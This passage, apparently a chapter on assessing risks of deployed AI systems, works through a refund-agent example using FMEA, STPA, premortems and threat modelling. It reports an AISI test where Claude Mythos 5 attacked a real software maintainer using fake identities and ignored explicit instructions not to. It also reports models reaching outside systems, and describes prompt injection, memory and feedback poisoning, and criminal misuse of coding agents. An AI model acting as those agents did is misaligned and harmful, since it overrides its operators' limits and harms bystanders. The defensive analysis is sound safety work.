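1. *Contextualize.* School leaders, teachers and members of the community describe their concerns in workshops or interviews. The evaluators add facts about the chatbot's purpose, its constraints and the stakes. They write a context brief that names the construct, in this case over-reliance, which means that teachers and students leave their own decisions to the chatbot.
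2. *Identify.* The evaluators decide what would count as evidence, such as teachers reviewing less of the chatbot's material, and plan how to collect it.
3. *Represent.* Teachers from different schools, with different levels of seniority and experience with AI, try the chatbot. Automated tests of the same construct can run alongside.
4. *Compare.* The analysts look at how often a teacher checks a quiz written by the chatbot against the required learning outcomes. They compare this with students' results and with transcripts of the conversations.
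5. *Learn.* The evaluators discuss the findings with the schools in plain language, so that the schools can act on them.
6. *Extend.* After launch, the schools and evaluators keep watching for over-reliance at the level of the district, the school, the classroom and the individual. What they find goes back into the context brief.

Replacing "over-reliance" with "how often the teacher checks the quiz" is useful because two people who disagree about whether a school relies too much on a chatbot can still agree on how to count checked quizzes. A low count doesn't necessarily mean the teacher relies too much on the chatbot. A teacher who has learned that the quizzes are good may reasonably check fewer of them, so the students' results matter as well.

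The retailer could do the same with wrongful refusals. Customers would probably say they want a fair hearing. One sign of an unfair hearing is a refused claim that staff decide, on review, the agent should have paid. Staff can count these cases in a random sample of refused claims, which would include claims from customers who never complained.

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this work is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. Their classroom example is only an illustration and has no results, so it is unclear how often the full process would find a problem that a cheaper one would miss. Relying on the people who turn up to a workshop is also risky, because they may not include those who would attack the system. The 4chan users who went after Tay, for example, would not have been on Microsoft's list of stakeholders.

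Khlaaf's categories probably give a small team the most benefit for its time, since someone can go through them in an afternoon. IBM's questions are most useful before the team has chosen a model. CIRCLE makes sense when a concern could decide whether to launch and nobody yet knows how to measure it.

### Test environments and internal use

An AI system can harm people before launch. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. The models worked as agents on tasks such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To learn the most the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks.

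AISI's *Incident Report* states that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of them, out of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

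The table for the refund agent also works for this test. The maintainer was a bystander. AISI had granted internet access so that the agents could download tools, but that access allowed far more. No one was watching the runs live, and AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only after the agent had started to act. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models. The models then became much more capable while the permission stayed the same, and AISI writes that it did not revisit its judgment quickly enough. A description of the setting should therefore name the model it was written for, and someone should review every permission when a stronger model replaces that one.

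AISI asks for caution in interpreting the incident because the public can't get these models in the configuration AISI tested. The 10 runs therefore aren't a good estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. But the test was still a deployment, because there were real people at the other end.

#### Instructions are weaker than limits

AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people, which leaves open whether a clearer description in the instructions would have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at AISI, using a simulated copy of the incident. Models on long tasks often continue from a summary of their earlier work, so the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

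Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set of clarifications. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The instruction lowered the rate a lot, but 12% is still far too high for an action of this kind. The rate might be lower if the instruction were in the main prompt, where operators would normally put it. The experiment also covers only cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often, perhaps partly because they more often recognised the test. Even so, an assessor should record separately what the instructions forbid and what the technical limits prevent. AISI (2026) similarly concludes in its October account that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves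 as expected.

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. Anthropic's October account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

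#### When the description is wrong

A description of the setting can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online.

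Anthropic then had trouble establishing which of its tests had been connected to the internet. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a connected set that contained the fourth case. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Trying to open a web page from inside the test environment before the first run would have taken much less work.

The retailer also needs to check whether the test version of its refund agent has access to the live payment system. If it does, testers can send real money to real customers. Microsoft made a similar mistake when a test reactivated Tay's public account.

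Use by a company's own staff also needs a description. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that prompt attacks matter less when a model is available only inside an organisation that controls its use. But internal systems may also have wider access to files and code, which makes other failures worse and could allow serious damage even without outside users. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers the possibility that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

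### Models without a single setting

One objection is that a general-purpose model has no single setting. The retailer can fill in the table because it knows what its agent is for, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public would have to write "almost anything" in the row for purpose (what EU law calls the intended purpose), and the other rows would be just as uninformative.

Khlaaf proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. Evaluating a general model for every conceivable task is hopeless, and no other safety-critical industry works that way. This approach gives deployers a clear job, but it is less helpful to the developer of a public chatbot, whose users decide what to do with it after its release.

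The developer can still describe classes of use, such as people asking about their own symptoms or programmers letting the model change their files. Each class gets its own table. The developer should group uses by what is at stake, who is asking and what the model can do, because topics alone are too broad. Khlaaf lists 17 application domains, and one of them, "human health", would include both a request to book an appointment and a question about a sudden, severe headache.

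The first list of classes will be partly wrong, so the developer should correct it with data on how people use the model. In the last stage of CIRCLE, evaluators track their original concerns, look for unexpected kinds of use, and revise the description when they find any. Schwartz and colleagues add that evaluators should collect no more data than they need, so that monitoring doesn't turn into surveillance of individuals.

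Usage data can mislead a developer who looks only at how common each class of use is. Self-harm was rare in WildChat, for example, so keeping only the most common classes would drop it. A class should stay on the list if its failures could be severe, even if it is rare. Data from an earlier product also can't reliably predict how people will use the next one, as Microsoft found when it released Tay after XiaoIce.

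Another weakness of classes is that a conversation can move from one to another. A student may start by asking for help with homework and later write about wanting to die. The retailer can handle a mild version of this problem by having its agent pass every safety question to staff. A general chatbot can't hand over everything outside one narrow job, so its developer also has to describe what happens when a conversation moves from a low-stakes class to a high-stakes one, and test those conversations as a separate class.

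## Finding failures that need no attacker

Even if every customer who writes to the refund agent is honest, the agent could refuse valid claims, pay some refunds twice or tell someone that a dangerous heater is safe. An assessor can find many failures of this kind before launch by going through the system methodically. (Deliberate attacks call for other methods.)

### Failure mode and effects analysis

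In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system part by part, or a process step by step, and asks how each could go wrong. According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), the method first appeared in a US military procedure in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied the standard version to an AI product. It has six steps:

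1. List what each part or step has to do.
2. Write down the ways in which it could fail, called failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Note what would reveal the failure, and score it from 1 (someone will almost certainly notice) to 10 (almost certainly nobody will).
6. Multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*, and deal with the highest numbers first.

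Three rows for the refund agent might look like this, with invented scores:

| Step | Failure and cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the claim | Refuses a valid claim after misreading a message in the customer's second language | Customer loses up to $200 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 270 |
| Answer a side question | Says a faulty heater is safe because the customer didn't mention a burning smell | Fire | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
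| Pay the refund | Pays twice because the payment system was slow to confirm and the agent tried again | Retailer loses up to $200 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

The detection scores differ because double payments show up in the accounts as losses and wrongful refusals don't.

An analyst who runs out of ideas can use the categories in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which cover data, tools and human processes as well as the model. For the refund agent, the analyst might then add a payment interface whose format changes overnight, or staff with no clear rule about when to take over a conversation.

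#### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Multiplying the scores ranks wrongful refusals well above a possible fire. That order might be defensible, since refusals would be much more common, but the multiplication doesn't justify it. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 10 doesn't mean twice as bad as a 5, and a fatal fire is far more than twice as bad as a lost refund. If double payments became more common and harder to notice (scoring, say, 9 and 6), their product would rise to 162, and the retailer would deal with them before the heater.

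The other two scores have the same problem. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the frequency of a failure runs from below 0.01% to above 5%, and the chance of missing it runs from below 1 in 10,000 to above 1 in 5. The frequency can therefore vary at least 500-fold and the chance of missing a failure at least 2,000-fold, while each score varies only tenfold.

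Suppose one failure occurs in 5% of the refund agent's 50,000 daily conversations and staff miss it one time in 10,000. It scores about 10 × 1 and goes unnoticed once every four days. Another failure occurs in 0.01% of conversations, and staff miss it one time in five. It scores about 1 × 10 and goes unnoticed once a day. Both products are 10, but the rarer failure goes unnoticed four times as often.

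The medical scale also labels a frequency below 0.01% as "failure unlikely". At the retailer's volume, that could mean almost five failures a day, so a deployer needs to set its own scale.

In 2019, the US and German associations that publish the car industry's main handbook (AIAG and VDA) replaced the product of the scores with a table that gives each combination of scores a high, medium or low *action priority*. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. The table gives the heater a high priority, wrongful refusals a medium one and double payments a low one. The scores still depend on judgement, but the table shows how much weight a rare, severe failure gets.

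A better ranking method doesn't help with failures that are missing from the list. FMEA examines one part at a time, so it tends to miss failures that arise from interactions between parts.

### System-theoretic process analysis

A system can fail even when every part does what its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with rental cars that once halted a ferry service in Washington state. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, so nobody could drive the cars off at the other end.

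Their method, *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is a person, organisation or program that directs something else. A control action is an order it gives, and feedback is the information it gets back. The analysis has four stages:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The retailer could lose money, customers could lose money that it owes them, and someone could get hurt. One hazard is that the retailer's records of what it has paid are wrong.
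2. **Draw who controls what.** Managers set the refund policy and the $200 limit. The agent applies the policy and sends refunds to the payment system. Staff approve larger refunds. The feedback includes payment confirmations, complaints and the 500 conversations that staff read the next day.
3. **Ask four questions of each control action**, to find the conditions in which it would be unsafe.
4. **Work out how each unsafe action could come about.**

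The drawing can show a problem before anyone asks the four questions. This one shows that staff rarely hear about a wrongly refused customer unless that customer complains.

#### Working through "issue a refund"

| Question | When it would be unsafe | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| What if the agent doesn't issue the refund? | The retailer owes the customer money | A photo of the damage fails to load, and the agent treats the claim as having no evidence |
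| What if it does? | An earlier refund for the same order is still pending | The payment system confirms late, and the agent treats the first attempt as a failure |
| What if it does so at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The customer's bank has already returned the money | The agent can't see card disputes |
| What if the action lasts too long or stops too soon? | Doesn't apply to a single refund | |

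The second question also covers a refund of the wrong amount or to the wrong card. Leveson and Thomas ask the last question only about actions that continue over time, so it applies to the permission to issue refunds but not to a refund itself. For example, managers might raise the $200 limit during a product recall and forget to lower it.

Each entry has to include the conditions that make the action unsafe, because issuing a refund is usually the right thing to do. "The agent issues a refund and the retailer loses money" is too vague to turn into a rule. A better entry is "The agent issues a refund while an earlier one for the same order is pending", because the rule would be to forbid exactly that. The payment system can enforce this rule by rejecting the duplicate, which is more reliable than instructing the agent not to issue it.

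The fourth stage also covers correct actions that have no effect. For example, the agent may issue a refund correctly, but the payment system may reject it because the customer's card has expired. If the agent isn't notified of the rejection, it will tell the customer that the money is on its way.

#### A leak without a broken part

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In the paper's example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. It had permission to read the calendar, change events and send emails, and the leak came from the combination of these permissions.

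Their analysis starts with the people affected and what each values. The user values privacy, so a leak counts as a loss, which leads to the rule that no email may contain private details that should be kept from its recipient. They propose that a program outside the agent check every tool call against such rules. It would block some calls, require others, let safe ones through and ask the user about unclear cases. An automated search of a mathematical model of the agent found leaks only when the rules were not enforced.

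That result holds only for the tools in the model and if the data have the right privacy labels. The refund agent could cause a similar leak by emailing the account holder about a pregnancy test that someone else in the household returned.

### Results on AI systems

*Beyond the ML Model* studied an image generator for artists. Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such products and held workshops with 15 artists. They then applied FMEA and STPA to three stages: preparing the training data, combining several models into a product, and an artist using the product. They found 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA.

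Both lists included the risk that a filter for non-English text could also remove new English words, a problem the team had not seen discussed elsewhere. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups might find the product less useful.

STPA also uncovered ways that coordination between teams could fail. For example, the ethics staff might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The product team might also never see the results from the filter that checks finished images. A test of the model would not reveal either problem.

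Each analysis of one stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, which many companies could manage. But the same person led all six analyses and could have carried ideas from one to the next, so the study is weak evidence that STPA finds more failures. It also doesn't show how many of the listed failures would really happen.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) again applies STPA to image generation for artists, and also to two medical systems, one that injects insulin automatically and one that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies. Even if an audit found the warnings accurate enough, a baby could still die because a doctor misread one or trusted it too much. The analysis also showed that the hospital's rules affect who is in control. If doctors must follow the warnings, the system is in effect directing them. The retailer should ask whether the staff who approve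 large refunds are in control of those decisions. If they have ten seconds for each refund and almost always agree with the agent, the agent is really making the decision.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models seem to make little use of such methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of identifying hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) similarly describes the use of established risk methods on these models as "comparatively limited".

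Mylius applied STPA to an agent working inside an AI company and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The resulting list of unsafe actions includes staff shutting the system down too late. A checklist of the model's faults would probably leave this out, because the fault lies with the staff.

Mylius also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and catching them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is impressive for the effort, though the judgement about prevented incidents was made in hindsight and the service was not an AI system.

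Leveson and Thomas go further and say that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, with fewer resources. They developed STPA, so this claim needs independent confirmation. In the interviews for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), machine-learning practitioners who had only had a five-minute introduction to each method liked the structure of both but expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams.

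A small team could begin with STPA on the few actions that move money or are hard to undo, then use FMEA on the steps that carry them out. Rismani and colleagues also suggest starting with STPA, because it gets harder later to change how the parts of a system interact.

### The premortem

In a *premortem*, a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique. The retailer's team might imagine that, six months after launch, the company has withdrawn the refund agent in embarrassment. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, and then they take turns reading them out. One person might write that the returns policy changed on the website but not in the agent's instructions, and another that the January rush left staff with no time to check large refunds.

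In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, participants explained imagined events, some set in the past and some in the future, some certain and some only possible. They gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the event was certain. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference by itself. The study did not measure whether the reasons were correct. Klein nevertheless cited it in 2007 when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and many popular accounts repeat the figure.

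The experiment therefore supports telling the team that the launch *has* failed, rather than that it might. It doesn't show that the extra reasons are good ones. A 2010 study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. This helps if they were overconfident, as people often are before a launch.

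I think the better argument for a premortem is that it makes raising worries part of the job. Someone who has worried about the returns policy for weeks may otherwise keep quiet to avoid seeming disloyal. A premortem takes about an hour, and its results can go into the FMEA or STPA.

### What developers leave out

The people who build a system can suggest ways it might fail, but they tend to think about the model rather than the setting in which it is used. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers name with harms that have happened. They collected about 461,000 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, from the sharing platform Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the template text unchanged.

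The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including duplicates. Rao and colleagues compared these with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database:

| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
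| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The biggest gap is in malicious use. Developers also gave relatively little attention to privacy and over-reliance, where the harm depends heavily on what people do with the system. Many of their entries, such as "makes mistakes", were too vague to act on. The incidents are much more specific. In one, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers.

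These percentages don't show how common each harm is. The incident database draws on news reports, which favour sudden and dramatic events over slow ones. Developers also copy one another's model cards, and the comparison counts the copies, so a few popular paragraphs could account for much of the 44%. A language model sorted the risks into categories, and its choices matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 50.

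Developers also have a good excuse, because someone who publishes a general model can't know that a retailer will use it for refunds. The retailer therefore has to list what its own customers and staff might do. It can check the list by reading about incidents with similar systems and asking whether the list would have included each one.

### Scenarios written by language models

A language model can write a hundred failure scenarios in a minute, and several tools use this ability. One of them, FarSight, which Rao and colleagues describe, shows developers news about related incidents and helps them explore possible harms while they are building a prototype. Zijie Wang and colleagues, who made FarSight, tested it in 2024 with 42 people who build such prototypes. Afterwards, the participants were better at identifying harms on their own.

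The evidence on full hazard analyses is older. In 2023, Yi Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to carry out STPA on a car's emergency braking and on a system for managing electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable without human help, but thought that a carefully designed collaboration between the two might do better than human experts alone. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence of how reliable they are now.

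A deployer can test how well a current model finds failures by using the deployer's own past cases. The retailer could take 20 past failures of its human refund service that never became public, and give the model only a description of the service from before they happened. If the model's scenarios cover 14 of the 20, it missed 30% of them. Staff can also mark which scenarios could really happen. If only 40 out of 100 could, someone has to read through 60 useless ones. People's past failures are an imperfect guide to an agent's future failures, but this test would still expose a model that only produces generic warnings.

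Software can also assign the FMEA scores. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists consistency as a benefit and the shortage of failure data for new systems as an obstacle. The retailer has no such data before launch, so the calculated scores would be consistent but still guesses.

An analysis tool can also introduce failures. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to do STPA. The hazards it identifies include an altered system description that steers the analysis, an unlogged call to the model, and a report issued with unresolved errors. Keeping the description, the model version and the raw output would let a reviewer trace where a scenario came from.

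### When to stop

Practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* doubted that they could identify every failure mode. They were right, and no method can remove this limit. STPA makes part of the work finite, because a system has a limited number of control actions and the analyst asks four questions about each. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete", but the analyst can still miss causes, or even control actions. If the retailer's drawing omits the agent's ability to change a delivery address, nobody will ask what happens when the agent changes one wrongly.

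Another objection is that two analysts will produce different lists. Rismani and colleagues accept that the result depends on the analyst's values and assumptions, and recommend that several different people do the analysis and compare their lists. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. Disagreement about scores can be useful too. If one person rates a failure's severity as 4 and another rates it as 8, they are probably imagining different scenarios, and the team should write down both.

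The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both lists missed. Suppose Ana and Ben work separately. Ana lists 30 failures and Ben lists 24, with 18 in common. Ben found 18 of Ana's 30, or 60%. If he finds 60% of all failures, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. Together they have listed 36, so about four remain to be found.

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that a failure found by one analyst is no more likely to be found by the other, which is rarely true here. Both analysts will tend to miss failures that are hard to imagine, especially if they have the same job, so the number they missed is probably higher than four. If the lists barely overlap, though, the team clearly needs to keep looking for failures.

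The retailer can reasonably stop once it has answered the four questions for every control action and has a concrete scenario for each unsafe action that could injure someone or cost a lot of money. Before stopping, it should hold one more session with people who haven't taken part, such as call-centre staff who handle refunds today. If they only come up with variations that the planned safeguards and tests already cover, further sessions are unlikely to be worth the time. For example, if the payment system rejects all duplicates, the team doesn't need to list every way a refund could be paid twice. If the new participants describe a new kind of harm, the team should go back to the drawing and find out why it was missing.

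## Finding misuse and attacks

If honest customers trigger a failure in one conversation in 10,000, the refund agent will mistakenly pay out at most about $1,000 a day. But a fraudster who works out what triggers the failure can repeat it in every conversation. An assessor therefore has to search for misuse separately, starting with the people who would want the agent to fail.

### Building a threat model

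Security engineers call this search *threat modelling*. It has five steps:

1. List what someone could take or damage. For the refund agent, this is the retailer's money, its customers' personal details and its reputation.
2. Name the adversaries. For each, write down the goal, access, skill, numbers and reward.
3. Mark every point where material from outside the company enters the system.
4. Pair each adversary with each entry point and write a *misuse case*, a sentence or two about what that person would do and what harm would follow.
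5. Note what would stop each case, or that nothing would.

The retailer's list of adversaries might look like this:

| Adversary | Goal | Access | Skill | Numbers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bored users | Make the agent write something absurd | Chat | Low | Hundreds | A funny screenshot |
| Fraudsters | Get refunds they aren't owed | Chat and attachments, through many accounts | Medium to high | Dozens | Up to $200 a claim |
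| Rivals | Make the retailer look bad | Chat, and documents that customers pass on | Medium | A few | Customers who switch |
| Organised crowds | Embarrass or swamp the retailer | Chat | Low for most members | Thousands within hours | Fun, or publicity for a protest |
| Insiders | Steal, or hide a theft | The agent's instructions, limits and records | Know the checks | One or two | Far more than $200 |

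Members of a crowd share what works, so the crowd is as skilled as its best member. Only one person had to discover Tay's "repeat after me" command for others to use it.

The reward gives a rough idea of how hard people will try. If a false claim takes five minutes and succeeds one time in 20, it earns $10 on average, or $120 an hour. Even an agent that turns down 95% of false claims would therefore attract fraudsters, unless failed attempts had consequences, for example if the retailer closed accounts after two false claims.

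*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) counts contractors, vendors and business partners as insiders, along with employees. These insiders know colleagues' names and current projects, while outsiders have only public information. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds an adversary who has compromised a supplier of the model or its tools. The retailer could easily forget this adversary, who never needs to contact it.

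The next table pairs the five adversaries with three routes into the system:

| | The conversation | Material the agent reads | Data it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bored users | Coax it into a ridiculous promise | Send a joke photo to get a silly reply | Give rude replies good ratings |
| Fraudsters | Claim that intact goods arrived broken | Attach faked photos of damage | Give good ratings whenever it pays without evidence |
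| Rivals | Get it to criticise the retailer's products | Circulate a complaint template that makes it refuse whoever uses it | Send false complaints about one brand |
| Organised crowds | Repeat one successful story thousands of times | Pass round a forged receipt | Agree to reward the same bad answer |
| Insiders | Keep every claim just under the level that staff check | Alter the refund policy that it follows | Label thefts as correct decisions |

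The last column will apply only if the retailer starts training new versions on old conversations.

### The conversation

Many attacks through the conversation involve no technical trick. A customer can falsely claim that a lamp arrived broken, just as they could to a shop assistant. But a shop assistant who hears the same story three times in a morning gets suspicious, while the agent starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so a story that works once will probably keep working.

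Other users try *direct prompt injection*, which means putting the overriding instructions in their own message. What they can gain depends on the system. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, notes that attackers usually try to get a plain chatbot to reveal forbidden information. If the system can run commands on a computer, attackers may be able to run their own code on it.

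*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) assumes that injection will sometimes succeed and examines whether the software around the model would then carry out the attacker's request. One of its examples is a refund that goes to the attacker's account. The retailer can block this by having the payment system send refunds only to the card that paid for the order. Nothing the attacker writes in the conversation can override this rule, because the payment system doesn't read the conversation.

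The rule doesn't stop fraudsters from getting an undeserved refund on their own card. To prevent that, the retailer needs a limit on refunds per customer and, for some goods, proof that the customer returned the item.

### Material the system reads

In *indirect prompt injection*, the user is honest, but something the system reads for them contains an attacker's instructions. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents and tool results as possible sources. The attack succeeds when the model treats the text as an instruction and acts on it. For example, a customer might forward a repair shop's report without knowing that it contains instructions for the agent. If the agent follows them, the customer could lose a refund or have private details exposed.

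The retailer can find these entry points by listing everything the agent reads and who can write it. Attachments are the obvious source, but suppliers may write the product names in order histories, and another company may write the payment system's error messages.

Telling the model to ignore instructions in attachments probably helps, but AISI's simulations showed that a model may disobey even an explicit instruction. Restricting what the agent can do after it opens a document is more reliable. For example, it could lose access to everything except the current order and need staff approval for any refund. The first restriction has almost no drawbacks, but the second takes staff time and makes honest customers wait.

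Agents that keep notes between conversations are also open to attacks on their memory. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes attackers who plant instructions in an agent's memory that can persistently change its behaviour. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the attacker is a user with no special privileges, and the victim is another user of the same agent. The refund agent has no such memory, but if the retailer adds shared notes to save time, it should add them to the threat model as a new entry point.

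### Data the system learns from

*Poisoning* means corrupting the data that a system learns from. A small group can supply a large share of that data by being very active. For example, if 1% of users send 50 messages each and everyone else sends one, then every 100 users send 149 messages, and the active 1% supplies 50 of those, or about a third.

More generally, if a share p of users each send m messages and the rest send one, the active group supplies

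pm / (pm + 1 − p)

of the total. The obvious defence is to weight the data by user, so that each person counts once however much they write. The active group's share then falls to 1%. A cap of five messages per user would bring it down to 5 / 104, or about 5%. Both measures fail if one person can open 50 accounts, so they work only as well as the retailer's checks on new accounts.

A small share of malicious feedback can still be harmful. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who could only write prompts and rate the answers. They trained a small language model on a mix of ordinary and malicious feedback, then asked it multiple-choice questions about a false piece of financial news. The model chose the false answer 34% of the time without malicious feedback, and 73% of the time with 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of malicious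 examples mattered more than their share.

If the retailer has 50,000 users, the active 1% sends 25,000 messages. Weighting by user cuts this to the equivalent of 500, which is still more than 100. The comparison is rough, because the experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters and a much simpler task. The attack was also much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16% of its answers repeated the false claim. But it was easier to make the model write insecure code, which appeared in 60% of its open-ended answers in a test with 200 malicious examples.

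#### Judging users by their record

Developers can also try to identify malicious users. Meta tested ways of doing this around the release of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to learn from the public. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that people who abuse a chatbot tend to do it repeatedly, so a user's other messages are evidence of whether a given message is abusive.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, measured how much this helps. They used labels supplied by users to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. When all the users were honest, its error rate was 4%. When half were trolls who mislabelled 80% of their messages, the error rate rose to 31%. Removing suspicious messages one by one reduced it to 19%, and also considering each user's record reduced it to 12%.

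The same defence raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when trolls sent only subtle abuse and labelled all of it safe. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) found that comparing several users' labels for the same message can work even if most of the users are trolls, provided that the trolls are consistent. This is because someone who always gives the wrong answer is informative once you know that they do. Random noise from a majority was harder to handle.

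These weaknesses are a good reason to delay training on new conversations. Evidence of fraud often arrives weeks after a conversation, when a bank disputes a payment or the retailer closes an account. If the retailer waits two months before training on a conversation, it can first remove conversations from those accounts. Staff can then review a sample of conversations from the most active users. They can also run the old and new versions of the system on a few hundred claims whose correct decisions they already know, and check every claim where the two versions disagree.

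### Using catalogues of attacks

A team can check its list of misuse cases against a public catalogue such as *ATLAS* (2020), maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. *ATLAS* groups attack techniques under 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. It also breaks case studies into steps and matches each step to a technique.

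MITRE and Microsoft released the first version with IBM, Nvidia and others, according to the University of South Australia. Its material comes from real attacks, demonstrations by security teams and academic research. Companies also submit cases, such as one from the security firm Trend Micro about poisoned data in a model hosted in the cloud.

ATLAS labels each technique "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", with "realized" meaning that attackers have used it in practice. For each technique, the retailer can write a misuse case or note why the technique doesn't apply. One case study should be relevant to a retailer that relies on customers' photos. It describes a man who applied for unemployment benefits in California with stolen identities, fake driver's licences and photos of himself in wigs. The automated check matched some of his selfies to the fake licences.

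OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a shorter list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Volunteers with security experience compile and rank the risks, with prompt injection first. The list also includes poisoning and "excessive agency", giving a system more permissions or independence than its job needs. A small team can discuss the ten risks in an afternoon, then use ATLAS to look up how particular attacks work.

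Both catalogues mostly record what someone has already done or published. They can't include a weakness that exists only in one retailer's refund rules, and a new kind of attack will be missing until somebody reports it.

Their entries can also be misleading. ATLAS files Tay under "Poison Training Data", which MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines as modifying a model's data or its labels. According to the case study, users skewed Tay's data through the "repeat after me" command, and Tay then repeated the abuse to innocent users without prompting. The evidence on Tay suggests that the command probably just made it echo text. A developer who relied on the ATLAS entry might guard the training data but leave a similar command in place.

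### Updating the model from real misuse

AI developers publish reports on misuse they have detected, and risk assessors can use these to correct their guesses about adversaries. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025, it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the agent against about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. The attackers posed as a security firm and split the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

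These reports affect two columns of the retailer's table, skill and numbers. Skill is less of a barrier because a model can supply some of it. The number of people is a worse guide to the number of attacks because one fraudster with an agent could submit thousands of different claims. The reports also suggest that checking one message at a time may miss a plan that is visible only across a whole account.

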